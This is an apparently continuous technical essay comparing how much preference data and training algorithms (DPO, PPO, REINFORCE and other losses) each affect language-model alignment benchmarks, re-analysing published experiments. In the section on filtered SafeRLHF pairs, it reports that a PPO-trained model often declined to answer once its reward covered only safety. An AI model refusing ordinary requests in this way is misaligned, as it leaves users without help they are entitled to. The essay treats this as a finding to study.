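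The overall average also understates the algorithm's effect in the categories where it matters. PPO gains a total of 6.5 points in coding, safety and reasoning but loses 2.5 in truthfulness, so its average gain across the six categories is 0.7. In the extreme case, Nectar, changing from DPO to PPO adds 5.4 points in reasoning and 6.6 in coding and removes 8.0 in truthfulness, yet the average changes by 0.3. A developer looking only at the average would miss that the two resulting models behave quite differently.

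### How much weight the shares can bear

Ivison and colleagues ran each combination once, because of the cost, so the "remainder" column mixes interaction and noise in unknown proportions.

An appendix to the paper reports what appears to be the same PPO configuration on UltraFeedback, with an average of 61.7 instead of the 62.2 in the main comparison. If two identical runs typically differ by half a point, the standard deviation of a single run is about 0.35 points. The remainder of 0.51, spread over its four degrees of freedom, implies a standard deviation of 0.36, so noise alone could account for all of it. One repeated run is very thin evidence for a noise estimate, but there is no sign in the overall averages that the benefit of PPO depends on the dataset.

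Noise of that size also matters when judging whether PPO is better. PPO leads by 0.6, 1.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2 points on the five datasets, and Ivison and colleagues report that its advantage is significant at the 5% level in a paired t-test. A test on these five differences gives t = 3.0 against a threshold of 2.78, so the published numbers support the claim, but narrowly. The gap between UltraFeedback and any other dataset is at least 3 points, so it doesn't need the same caution.

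The shares also depend on the number of options, because five datasets have more opportunities to produce a spread than two algorithms do. Comparing gaps in points avoids this problem. Across the ten possible pairs of datasets, the average gap is 2.8 points, about four times the effect of changing the algorithm. The smallest gap, between HH-RLHF and Nectar, is 0.7 points, which is as large as PPO's average lead. A developer choosing between those two datasets would gain about as much from switching algorithm as from switching data.

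The overall result depends less on which datasets are included than it might have. Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback, the two extremes, contribute 93% of the sum of squares for the data. Without them, the remaining datasets (StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar) have means between 57.0 and 58.6, and the total sum of squares falls from 44.8 to 2.6. The dataset still accounts for about 91% of that total, the algorithm for 6% and the remainder for 2%. With any two of the five datasets, the data's share is between 76% and 96%.

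The safety share depends much more on a single dataset. Without Chatbot Arena, all the safety scores lie between 91.8 and 93.4, and the total sum of squares drops from 665.7 to 2.6. The 89% therefore comes almost entirely from the fact that training on Chatbot Arena made the model much less safe. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers on that platform tend to prefer more toxic responses.

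PPO did less damage on Chatbot Arena, with a safety score of 79.4 against DPO's 67.3. This may be an advantage of PPO, or PPO may only have learned less from those pairs. The other scores fit the second explanation better, since PPO also ended closer to the SFT model than DPO did in reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following. An algorithm that learns less from bad data will look safer, but that is not a reason to choose it when the data are good. PPO doesn't seem to learn less in general, because on UltraFeedback it moved further from the SFT model than DPO did in most categories.

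Ivison and colleagues tuned the settings for both algorithms only on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, so the runs on StackExchange, Chatbot Arena and Nectar used settings chosen for other data. This might partly explain DPO's collapse in coding on Nectar, for example. It's hard to tell which way this biases the comparison. It could inflate UltraFeedback's lead, and with it the share of the differences attributed to data, but HH-RLHF had the same advantage and still finished slightly behind Nectar.

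### Why 8% for data and 2.5% for PPO are not comparable

According to the paper's abstract, high-quality preference data improves instruction following and truthfulness by "up to 8%", while switching from DPO to PPO brings gains of at most 2.5% on math and 1.2% on general tasks. Readers tend to compare the 8% with the 2.5%. For example, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey published in January 2026, cites "an 8% improvement from better data vs. 2.5% from PPO over DPO" as evidence that data quality matters more.

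The two figures have different baselines and come from different benchmarks. The 8% is the gain of a DPO-trained model over the SFT model, which had received no preference training. DPO on UltraFeedback scored 52.8 in instruction following and the SFT model 44.2, a gain of 8.6 points. This gain combines the effect of doing preference training at all with the effect of using good data. The 2.5% is the difference between two models that both received preference training on the same data. On GSM8K, the grade-school math benchmark, PPO scored 53.0 and DPO 50.5, a score that appears in Ai2's *Model Card for Tulu V2.5 PPO 13B*.

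Isolating the effect of better data requires comparing datasets under the same algorithm. Under DPO, UltraFeedback scores 4.7 points higher in instruction following than the average of the other four datasets, which is 48.1. Switching from DPO to PPO on UltraFeedback adds 1.6 points. In truthfulness, UltraFeedback's advantage is 8.6 points, and PPO adds 2.2. The data still have the larger effect, but the abstract's figures don't measure how much larger.

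Using the SFT model or the other four datasets as the baseline makes almost no difference to the overall average, because the SFT model scored 56.8 and the other four datasets average 56.9 under DPO. DPO on a typical dataset from this group therefore barely changed the overall average, and the gain from preference training came mainly from UltraFeedback.

Some benchmarks would reverse the ranking. The scores below all come from runs on UltraFeedback, and each row adds one change to the row above it. (The model card lists the SFT model's average as 62.8, evidently a slip; the paper has 56.8.)

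| Model | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Average over all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 46.0 | 10.4 | 56.8 |
| DPO | 50.5 | 16.0 | 61.0 |
| PPO, 13B reward model | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |

On AlpacaEval 2, changing from DPO to PPO adds 10.1 points, almost twice what DPO had added to the SFT model. Citing this gain in an abstract to show that the algorithm matters more would be as misleading as citing the 8%, though both figures are accurate.

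Lambert makes a better comparison in *RLHF roundup*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, by dividing the experiment into steps on the overall average. DPO on HH-RLHF adds 1.3 points to the SFT model, replacing HH-RLHF with UltraFeedback adds 2.9, and replacing DPO with PPO adds 1.2. All three steps use the same scale, and the data step is the effect of one dataset over another. Its size still depends on the starting dataset. Lambert himself calls HH-RLHF noisy, and starting from Nectar would have made the data step 1.8 points.

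The gain from each change also depends on the order in which the changes are made. In the capped runs, going from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback under DPO adds 3.2 points, and then changing to PPO adds 1.2. Changing to PPO first, while still on HH-RLHF, adds only 0.1, and then changing the data adds 4.3. The total is 4.4 points either way. Making one change at a time attributes any interaction to the last change, which is a good reason to prefer main effects from the full grid.

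*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also credits Ivison and colleagues with showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good. Their scores suggest the opposite. UltraFeedback is the best dataset in the grid, and PPO leads DPO by 1.2 points on it, as large a lead as on any other dataset. DPO comes closest to PPO on HH-RLHF, which researchers in this area don't regard as especially good.

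### Larger reward models, and reward models trained on more data

PPO has two components that DPO lacks, the reward model and the prompts for the second stage, and Ivison and colleagues varied both. They trained four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion, on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture they call Mix. Mix combines UltraFeedback with HelpSteer, Nectar, StackExchange, HH-RLHF and PRM800k, a dataset of labeled math solutions.

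They first tested the reward models without PPO, in two ways. RewardBench consists of pairs of responses in which the better one is known, and it measures how often the reward model scores that one higher. In the best-of-N test, the SFT model writes 16 responses to each prompt and the reward model picks one as the answer. All four reward models chose from the same responses, so any difference in results comes from their scores. They then ran PPO with each reward model, always on UltraFeedback's prompts.

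| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain over SFT | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, Mix | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, Mix | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The 13B UltraFeedback model is the worst of the four in both direct tests, yet PPO with it produced the second-best final model. The 13B Mix model has by far the highest RewardBench score and led to the lowest average after PPO. Whatever RewardBench measures, it was a poor guide here to which reward model would train a better language model. The best-of-16 test got the winner right, but it exaggerated the differences: the four gains span 4.5 points and the four averages after PPO only 1.2. (The best-of-16 test covers only the benchmarks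 with long written answers, so the two scales aren't strictly the same.)

Training the reward model on a more varied mixture of pairs made the final model slightly worse, by 0.6 points at 13B and 1.0 at 70B. The loss was much bigger in math. Using the 70B reward model instead of the 13B one raised GSM8K by 5.0 points when both were trained on UltraFeedback, but by only 0.5 when both were trained on the mixture, even though the mixture contains math data. Ivison and colleagues suspect that noisy StackExchange data in the mixture may have hurt the 70B reward model's scores on coding pairs in RewardBench, since a larger model has more capacity to fit that data, but they did not test this.

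The two UltraFeedback rows come close to testing the theory of Shi and colleagues. With the stronger reward model, PPO's lead over DPO grows from 1.2 to 1.8 points on average and from 2.5 to 7.5 on GSM8K, which is the direction the theory predicts. But the 0.6-point increase in the average is about the size of the gap between the two apparently identical PPO runs, and most of it comes from math. The test is also not quite clean, because the KL penalty changed along with the reward model. According to Ai2, the run with the 70B reward model used a penalty of 0.0325 instead of the usual 0.05 because larger reward models did better with a smaller penalty. Ivison and colleagues see this as a benefit of the bigger model, which tolerated a weak penalty better than the 13B one.

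### Prompts for the PPO stage

The second stage of PPO needs only unlabeled prompts, which are easy to collect, so a developer can choose prompts that target a particular skill. Ivison and colleagues tried this for math with three sets of about 20,000 prompts or fewer: a random sample from UltraFeedback, math-related prompts collected from various datasets, and the GSM8K training questions. They ran PPO on each set with each of the four reward models and tested the resulting models on GSM8K.

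With the GSM8K training questions and a 70B reward model, accuracy reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. This is the largest effect in the paper that involves no new labels, but it needed a strong reward model. The 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with either set of math prompts than with UltraFeedback's own prompts, probably because it could not accurately score answers to questions unlike those in its training data. The 13B Mix and 70B UltraFeedback reward models had similar trouble with the collected math prompts.

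The prompts came from the test's training questions, so the gain on that test is weak evidence of better math in general and even weaker evidence of greater helpfulness. The researchers therefore also built a general-purpose set by adding 20,000 math prompts and 20,000 coding prompts to those of UltraFeedback, then sampling 60,908 from the pool to match UltraFeedback's size.

| Reward model | Prompts | GSM8K | Coding | Average |
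|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 47.7 | 62.2 |
| | Mixed | 54.5 | 47.8 | 61.9 |
| 13B, Mix | UltraFeedback | 51.0 | 46.8 | 61.6 |
| | Mixed | 50.5 | 43.8 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 47.3 | 62.8 |
| | Mixed | 56.5 | 48.4 | 62.4 |
| 70B, Mix | UltraFeedback | 51.5 | 46.1 | 61.8 |
| | Mixed | 52.0 | 44.9 | 61.1 |

The mixed prompts lowered the overall average with all four reward models, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. They were meant to improve math and coding, but the average change in GSM8K was zero, and coding fell by 0.75 points. Adding all the math and coding prompts to the whole of UltraFeedback also brought no improvement. The researchers think UltraFeedback was already diverse enough.

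These eight runs cross three factors within PPO. With the other two factors averaged out, training the reward model on the mixture instead of UltraFeedback lowers the average score by 1.0 points, using mixed prompts lowers it by 0.5, and using a 70B reward model instead of a 13B one raises it by 0.4. Even within PPO, the choice of preference pairs had the biggest effect, though all three effects are small enough for noise to matter.

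### The ranking of the four factors

Ivison and colleagues conclude that preference data quality matters most, followed by the choice of algorithm, the quality of the reward model, and the prompts for the PPO stage. They therefore recommend a strong synthetic dataset, PPO training, and, if possible, a large reward model. They add that those short of computing power can use a 13B reward model, which does almost as well.

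For the overall average, the evidence for ranking the dataset first is strong, since a better dataset adds several points and PPO adds about one. The evidence for ranking the algorithm above the reward model is weaker, with gains of 1.2 and 0.6 points on a single dataset and one run for each. The order of the reward model and the prompts depends on whether one ranks factors by the largest improvement each can offer or by how much each moves the score in either direction, because a poor choice of prompts lowered the score as much as a bigger reward model raised it.

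For math, the lower three places in the paper's ranking come out in nearly the opposite order. Relative to DPO on UltraFeedback, PPO added 2.5 points on GSM8K, and the larger reward model added another 5.0. The best run with GSM8K's own training questions scored 4 points above that. The switch from DPO to PPO alone therefore contributed least. But only PPO can use a reward model and unlabeled prompts, so all 11.5 points could reasonably be credited to the algorithm, which would make it much more important for math than the paper's ranking implies. Which figure applies depends on what a developer is deciding. A developer with a fixed budget who is comparing a DPO run with the simplest PPO run should expect a gain of 2.5 points.

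The ranking also does not account for the starting model, which none of the main experiments varied. Ai2 lists a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model trained with DPO at 69.4 on the same average, 8.4 points above the 13B version. That difference is larger than the gap between Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback in the grid. On this suite at least, neither the data nor the algorithm makes up for a smaller model.

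### The check on Llama 3 8B

To see whether the pattern held for another starting model, Ivison and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They fine-tuned it on the same example answers as Tülu 2 and kept the DPO and PPO settings they had used for Llama 2. They used only UltraFeedback as preference data, so this check covers the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts, but not the effect of the dataset.

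| Llama 3 8B model | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.0 | 58.6 | 56.4 | 59.2 | 92.8 | 42.6 | 61.3 |
| DPO | 59.4 | 56.2 | 55.6 | 71.4 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 64.1 |
| PPO, 8B reward model | 59.5 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 69.6 | 91.4 | 56.0 | 64.9 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 58.5 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 72.8 | 91.8 | 55.8 | 65.8 |
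| PPO, 70B reward model, mixed prompts | 58.3 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 62.4 | 91.0 | 53.0 | 58.9 |

On Llama 3, PPO is ahead of DPO by 0.8 points with the 8B reward model and by 1.7 with the 70B one, much as on Llama 2. One sentence in the paper states that DPO performs better than PPO on Llama 3, but this is probably a slip, since the scores contradict it. With the 8B reward model, PPO's lead comes almost entirely from instruction following, where it is 5.6 points ahead. The two algorithms had tied in that category on Llama 2. PPO's coding advantage, which had appeared on every dataset in the grid, has shrunk to 0.3 points, and both algorithms left the model slightly worse at coding than before. Which skills benefit most from PPO seems to depend on the starting model.

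In the last row, mixed prompts lowered performance by 6.9 points, compared with 0.4 on Llama 2 with the same size of reward model. Reasoning fell by 20 points, although the added prompts were about math and code, and the model ended up worse than it had been before preference training. Ivison and colleagues describe this as mixed prompts not improving performance, which understates the drop. With a single run, we can't tell whether the prompts caused it or PPO had become unstable with settings carried over from another model. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the team had not had the same success with PPO on other base models as on Llama 2. If instability is the cause, it is a drawback of PPO that the main grid does not show, because all five PPO runs there beat DPO.

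## Other experiments that vary both data and algorithm

The Tülu 2 grid replaced whole datasets. Also in 2024, Xu and colleagues kept one dataset and changed in turn the starting model, the selection of pairs and the source of the responses. Their main safety test used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is from the same generation as the models in the grid.

### One loss, safety rates from 55% to 99.9%

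SafeRLHF contains more than 30,000 expert comparisons, with each response labeled safe or unsafe. Xu and colleagues started from a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of example answers to general instructions. They scored the trained models' responses with two evaluation models published with SafeRLHF, one for helpfulness and one for harm, and used neither in training. Helpfulness is scored relative to Beaver, a model from the makers of SafeRLHF, so a negative score means less helpful than Beaver. Lower harm scores are better.

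| Algorithm | Starting model | Preference pairs | Helpfulness | Harm | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alpaca SFT | None | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| DPO | Alpaca SFT | All | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO | SafeRLHF SFT | All | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| DPO | SafeRLHF SFT | Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| DPO | SafeRLHF SFT | Also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
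| DPO, 1 round | SafeRLHF SFT | Written by the model | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
| DPO, 4 rounds | SafeRLHF SFT | Written by the model | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
| PPO | Alpaca SFT | All | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO | SafeRLHF SFT | All | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

With the same starting model and the same pairs, PPO scored 44 points higher than DPO on safety. Xu and colleagues suspected that the Alpaca model's training text was too different from SafeRLHF. They fine-tuned the model further on the safe responses in SafeRLHF and ran DPO again, which raised its safety score by 16.4 points.

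Next they removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe. In such a pair the "chosen" response is merely less harmful than the other, but DPO still pushes the model towards it. Removing these pairs improved safety by 9 points and helpfulness by 4.1. Also removing the pairs with two safe responses brought safety to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness by 5.3 points. This drop is expected, because these were the only pairs in which the labeling rule favored the more helpful response.

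In the last step, the model wrote new responses, a reward model labeled them, and DPO trained the model on the new pairs. Each further round used the latest model as the reference model. Safety reached 99.7% after two rounds.

Four of the runs form a crossed experiment, with two starting models and two algorithms (DPO and PPO) on the full set of pairs. On average, PPO adds 36 points to the safety rate and the better-matched starting model adds 8. The interaction is 16 points, since the better start helps DPO and does almost nothing for PPO. Some of this interaction is a ceiling effect, because a model with a 99.5% safety rate has little left to gain. Helpfulness has no such ceiling. PPO adds 6.0 points to it, and the better start adds 2.6 under DPO and 2.8 under PPO, so there is hardly any interaction.

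The 55.4% run and the 99.9% run use the same DPO loss. Researchers who had tested only the first combination would have credited the algorithm with 44 points of safety that a different starting model and different pairs can also supply. But the repeated rounds also use two parts of PPO: the model writes its own responses, and a reward model judges them. If those parts count as algorithm, Xu and colleagues made DPO more like PPO and found that it became about as safe. If they count as data, nearly all of the safety gap came from the data. The experiment can't settle which description is right, but it shows that comparing DPO with PPO involves at least three differences: the loss, who writes the responses, and whether a reward model scores them.

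The gap in helpfulness is harder to explain away. After four rounds, DPO scored 7.4 points lower on helpfulness than PPO from the same starting model. Only one DPO run in the table beat even one PPO run on helpfulness. It was trained without the pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and it scored 2.46, against 1.69 for PPO from the weaker starting model.

In the same paper's summary comparison, the DPO and PPO rows for Llama 2 differ in starting model, data and algorithm at once, so they separate the effects of these factors less well than the steps above. The DPO row (95.8% safe) repeats the scores of the run with the matched start and the fully filtered pairs, while the PPO row (99.5%) repeats those of the run with the Alpaca start and all the pairs. On Llama 1, repeated DPO was slightly safer than PPO (100% against 98.6%) and again less helpful.

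### The same filters under PPO

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues applied the two filters to PPO as well, which gives three sets of pairs and two algorithms.

| Preference pairs | Helpfulness, DPO | Helpfulness, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.62 | 1.69 | 71.8% | 99.5% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 5.88 | 80.8% | 92.6% |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | −8.04 | 95.8% | 94.9% |

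Removing the doubly unsafe pairs raised helpfulness almost equally under both algorithms, by 4.1 points for DPO and 4.2 for PPO. The second filter hurt PPO far more than DPO, leaving the DPO model more helpful and slightly safer. Xu and colleagues report that the PPO model often declined to answer. The remaining pairs train the reward model only on safety, and a refusal is always safe, so optimizing that reward more thoroughly leads to more refusals.

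The data matter much more than the algorithm for helpfulness here. PPO leads by only 0.5 points on average across the three sets of pairs, while the average of the two algorithms ranges from −5.5 to 4.2 depending on the set. PPO's average lead is small because it won by more than 3 points on two sets and lost by 5 on the third. The algorithm matters more for safety, where PPO leads by 13 points on average and the three sets differ by at most 10.

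The first row is not quite a fair comparison, because its PPO score comes from the Alpaca start and its DPO score from the SafeRLHF start. Using the PPO score from the better start would widen PPO's lead in that row to 6.1 points of helpfulness.

### Conversation: HH-RLHF

The results on HH-RLHF follow the same pattern with smaller gaps. PPO had a reward score of 0.718, DPO 0.611, and the SFT model 0.532. DPO with repeated rounds on its own responses scored 0.678, closing just over 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. Two older methods that also learn from stored responses, RRHF and PRO, scored 0.523 and 0.529, below the SFT model. Methods that learn from stored responses can therefore differ from each other nearly as much as DPO differs from PPO.

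The gap between PPO and DPO was smaller when GPT-4 and people judged the responses than when the reward model scored them. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties, a difference that could be due to chance. People preferred PPO to DPO by 45% to 29%, and to DPO with repeated rounds by 38% to 33%. GPT-4 agreed with the human judges only about 60% of the time.

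Xu and colleagues varied the data by training both algorithms on helpful-base, a part of HH-RLHF, and comparing the results with those from the full set.

| Preference pairs | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-base only | 0.544 | 0.602 |
| Full set | 0.615 | 0.718 |

On average, the full set adds 0.094 and PPO adds 0.081. By sums of squares, the data accounts for 56% of the variance, the algorithm for 41% and their interaction for 3%. This split is much more even than in the Tülu 2 grid, where the data accounted for 96%, partly because the two sets of pairs here come from the same source. The sets also differ in both size and subject matter, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped.

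PPO's lead over DPO also depended on the KL penalty $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.629 and DPO's from 0.611 to 0.597, which narrowed the gap from 0.107 to 0.032. A comparison run only at 0.2 would have shown a near tie.

### Code, where tests replace the labeler

Programs are easier to judge than many other responses, because running them against test cases shows whether they work. Xu and colleagues used two sets of competitive programming problems, APPS and CodeContest, and started from versions of Code Llama, Meta's model for code. On APPS, PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise, so it needed no reward model. For DPO, they had the starting model write five programs per problem and used the tests to sort them into correct and incorrect. If none worked, they used a correct solution from the dataset as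 the chosen response.

The table gives the share of APPS test problems solved within five attempts, for introductory, interview-level and competition problems in that order.

| Model | SFT | DPO on own programs | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 30.0 / 7.8 / 2.8% | 20.9 / 3.4 / 1.3% | 29.4 / 7.6 / 2.4% |
| Code Llama 13B | 33.7 / 8.7 / 3.6% | 33.0 / 8.0 / 2.8% | 36.4 / 11.5 / 4.6% |
| Code Llama 34B | 38.6 / 10.1 / 3.9% | 34.2 / 9.3 / 3.7% | 44.4 / 18.0 / 9.1% |

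DPO scored below the SFT model at every size and difficulty. PPO scored slightly below the SFT model at 7B, 1 to 3 points above it at 13B, and 5 to 8 points above it at 34B.

DPO did worse on CodeContest, which is harder. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten of them. The 34B SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset solved none, and Xu and colleagues report that the DPO model produced many meaningless snippets of code. DPO trained on the model's own programs solved 3.2%.

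Label noise cannot explain these failures, because the tests label programs almost perfectly. The source of the responses might explain them. On CodeContest, DPO learned from other people's programs, while PPO learned from its own. The APPS set-up looks more even, but its fallback rule could also have mixed sources. If the starting model solved the training problems about as rarely as the interview-level test problems, around nine in ten training prompts would have needed a chosen response from the dataset and a rejected one from the model. Such pairs differ in authorship as well as correctness, so DPO can lower its loss by learning to write less like the model and more like the dataset. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

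A smaller experiment with Code Llama 13B on APPS gives some support to the idea that distance from the data is the trouble.

| Starting model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuned on APPS | 12.8% | 15.1% |

PPO's advantage over DPO is 13.6 points when training starts from the pre-trained model but only 2.3 points when it starts from the fine-tuned model, so the algorithm's main effect of 7.9 points is a poor estimate for either case. An apparent repeat of the DPO run from the fine-tuned model scored 12.0% instead of 12.8%, so the 2.3-point advantage is probably more than noise, though not by a wide margin.

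The comparison on code also gives PPO a practical advantage. Xu and colleagues trained with PPO for 16 passes over the data and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. They trained with DPO for only one pass because it was already making the model worse.

### A tie at Ai2 and a large gap at NVIDIA

Ai2 compared DPO and PPO again while developing Tülu 3, the successor to Tülu 2. The team trained a reward model on a preference mix from the middle of the project and ran PPO on the same prompts that DPO used. They tried four KL penalties between 0.01 and 0.05, and the best PPO run had an average score slightly below DPO's. In an earlier test on UltraFeedback alone, the scores were also close, with the SFT model at 55.7, DPO at 55.2 and two PPO runs at 54.5 and 55.5.

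The team trained the reward model once, without tuning it, and expected that more tuning could raise PPO's score. In the Tülu 2 experiments a larger reward model had helped PPO, especially in math, so an untuned reward model is a serious disadvantage. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times the machine time, and the team chose DPO for that reason. The result is good evidence that PPO isn't reliably better at a first attempt, but weaker evidence of how the two would compare after equal effort. It doesn't show the effect of the data, since the comparison used only one mix.

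Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found much larger differences between algorithms. Their starting model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, was far stronger than those in the experiments above. They mainly studied the format of the labels. In the existing HelpSteer2 dataset, people rated each response separately from 0 to 4. Wang and colleagues published preferences for the same prompts and responses, in which people said which response was better and by how much, from "slightly" to "much". The two formats agree closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in ratings. But when two responses had the same rating, people still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

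Whether the labels were ratings or preferences hardly affected the reward model. On RewardBench, a model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. One trained on the preferences scored 91.5 with the ordinary loss and 92.7 with a loss that gave strong preferences more weight. A model trained on the ratings and then the preferences scored 93.7, so the two sets of labels contain some different information.

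An appendix reports experiments that train on each of the two kinds of label with both DPO and PPO. The DPO run on ratings used pairs of responses and treated the higher-rated response in each pair as the chosen one.

| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO, ratings | DPO, preferences | PPO, ratings | PPO, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 8.22 | 8.61 | 8.66 | 8.71 | 8.74 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 38.1 | 32.6 | 40.4 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
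| Arena-Hard | 55.7 | 47.7 | 52.8 | 49.3 | 58.6 |

Using preferences instead of ratings adds 6.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.2 on Arena-Hard, averaged over the two algorithms. PPO adds 4.5 and 3.7. The labels have the larger effect on both benchmarks, but the gap between the two effects is weak evidence because each score has a margin of error of roughly 3 points. The PPO runs also differ in more than their labels. The reward model for the ratings came from an earlier Llama 3 model and had a different design, and only the PPO run on the preferences used a second round of training.

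Wang and colleagues then tried a third algorithm, REINFORCE, on the preference dataset's prompts with the same reward model as PPO. REINFORCE is an older reinforcement learning method that doesn't use PPO's value model. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and training compared each response's score with the average of the other three. The model trained with REINFORCE scored 57.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 85.0 on Arena-Hard, 13.8 and 26.4 points above PPO. These gaps are about twice the effect of the labels on AlpacaEval 2 and more than three times their effect on Arena-Hard.

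So whether data or algorithm matters more in this paper depends on which algorithms are compared. The data have the larger effect when the choice is between DPO and PPO, but the algorithm has by far the larger effect when REINFORCE is included. Three versions of DPO that differed in how they used the strength of the preferences scored within 0.7 points of one another on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.3 on Arena-Hard, so an experiment restricted to those would have found almost no effect of the algorithm.

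Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to PPO's value model, which can bias training and make it unstable. They also found PPO more sensitive to its settings. REINFORCE also lengthened responses, to about 2,200 characters on MT-Bench, compared with 1,843 for PPO and 1,502 for DPO. All three benchmarks use a judge model, and only AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, so the 26 points on Arena-Hard could be partly due to longer answers.

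### Cleaned data and eight losses

After the Tülu 2 grid, the broadest crossing of data with losses is in *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025). Yeh and Li tested ways of removing unreliable pairs from HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. For Llama 3 8B, they crossed three versions of each dataset with eight losses. The first version was the original data. The second left out every pair where at least four of six public reward models preferred the rejected response. The third kept only the 6,000 most complex prompts, judged by how many topic tags another model gave them.

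The losses were DPO and seven alternatives: CPO, SLiC, KTO, AOT, IPO, rDPO and ORPO. All of them learn from stored responses. KTO uses single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs, and ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with preference training in one stage. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the results.

Leaving out pairs by vote raised the average reward in 30 of the 32 combinations of loss and dataset, and keeping complex prompts raised it in 25. Which method worked better depended on the loss. Voting was better on all four datasets with DPO and ORPO and on three with AOT, while complex prompts were better on three with KTO and CPO. Yeh and Li suggest that AOT and ORPO are more sensitive to wrong labels and so gain more from a method that removes them. They suggest that KTO and rDPO, which are built to tolerate noise, gain more from informative prompts. This is plausible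 for KTO. For rDPO, each method gave the higher average reward on two datasets, and only the judge model's comparisons leaned toward complex prompts, as the explanation requires.

Averaging the published rewards over one factor gives the main effect of the other. The gaps below are the average differences between two versions of the data and between two losses.

| Dataset | Gap between versions of the data | Gap between losses | Best combination |
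|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.63 | 0.91 | DPO with voting |
| UltraFeedback | 0.31 | 0.43 | ORPO with voting |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 1.41 | DPO with voting |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.18 | 0.42 | ORPO with voting |

On every dataset, changing the loss shifts the score 1.4 to 2.3 times as much as cleaning the data does. This is the opposite of the Tülu 2 ranking, but the data varies much less here. Cleaning removes some of the pairs and leaves the source of the responses unchanged, whereas switching from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback changes nearly everything about the data.

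Testing more cleaning methods would also have changed the ranking. With DPO alone, Yeh and Li tried 13 methods, and on PKU-SafeRLHF the resulting rewards ranged from 3.2 to 8.5, compared with 6.3 for the uncleaned data. Rewards for the eight losses on uncleaned data ranged only from 3.6 to 6.3, so the worst cleaning method did more damage than the worst loss. Flipping the labels of suspect pairs was usually worse than deleting the pairs, probably because many of them had a poor prompt or two poor responses, which relabeling could not fix.

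A few of the scores look odd. On UltraFeedback, ORPO with voting reached 6.5, while no other combination passed 4.3. On HelpSteer2, voting cut CPO's reward from 6.9 to 4.3, yet the judge model rated the model trained on cleaned data at least as good as the one trained on uncleaned data 70.5% of the time. That figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good models would score above 50%. The design also has a confound. Before preference training, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses in its dataset, so cleaning changed the starting model as well as the preference pairs.

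### Crossed designs from 2026

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested how well a model trained in one domain does in another, such as summarizing news after learning from people's preferences about summaries of Reddit posts. They crossed DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO with several choices of training data, on two pre-trained models and three tasks. PPO and GRPO generate their own responses during training. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) resembles PPO without the value model, and scores each response relative to a group of others for the same prompt.

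For Llama 3.1 8B, these are the percentages of news summaries that a judge model preferred to the reference summary:

| Training data | DPO | KTO | ORPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 38.3 | 51.1 | 35.3 | 58.8 |
| SFT on Reddit and news, preferences from Reddit | 68.5 | 55.4 | 57.0 | 60.7 |
| SFT on news, preferences from Reddit | 56.8 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 63.1 |
| Synthetic news pairs for both stages | 78.5 | 83.0 | 82.4 | 80.2 |

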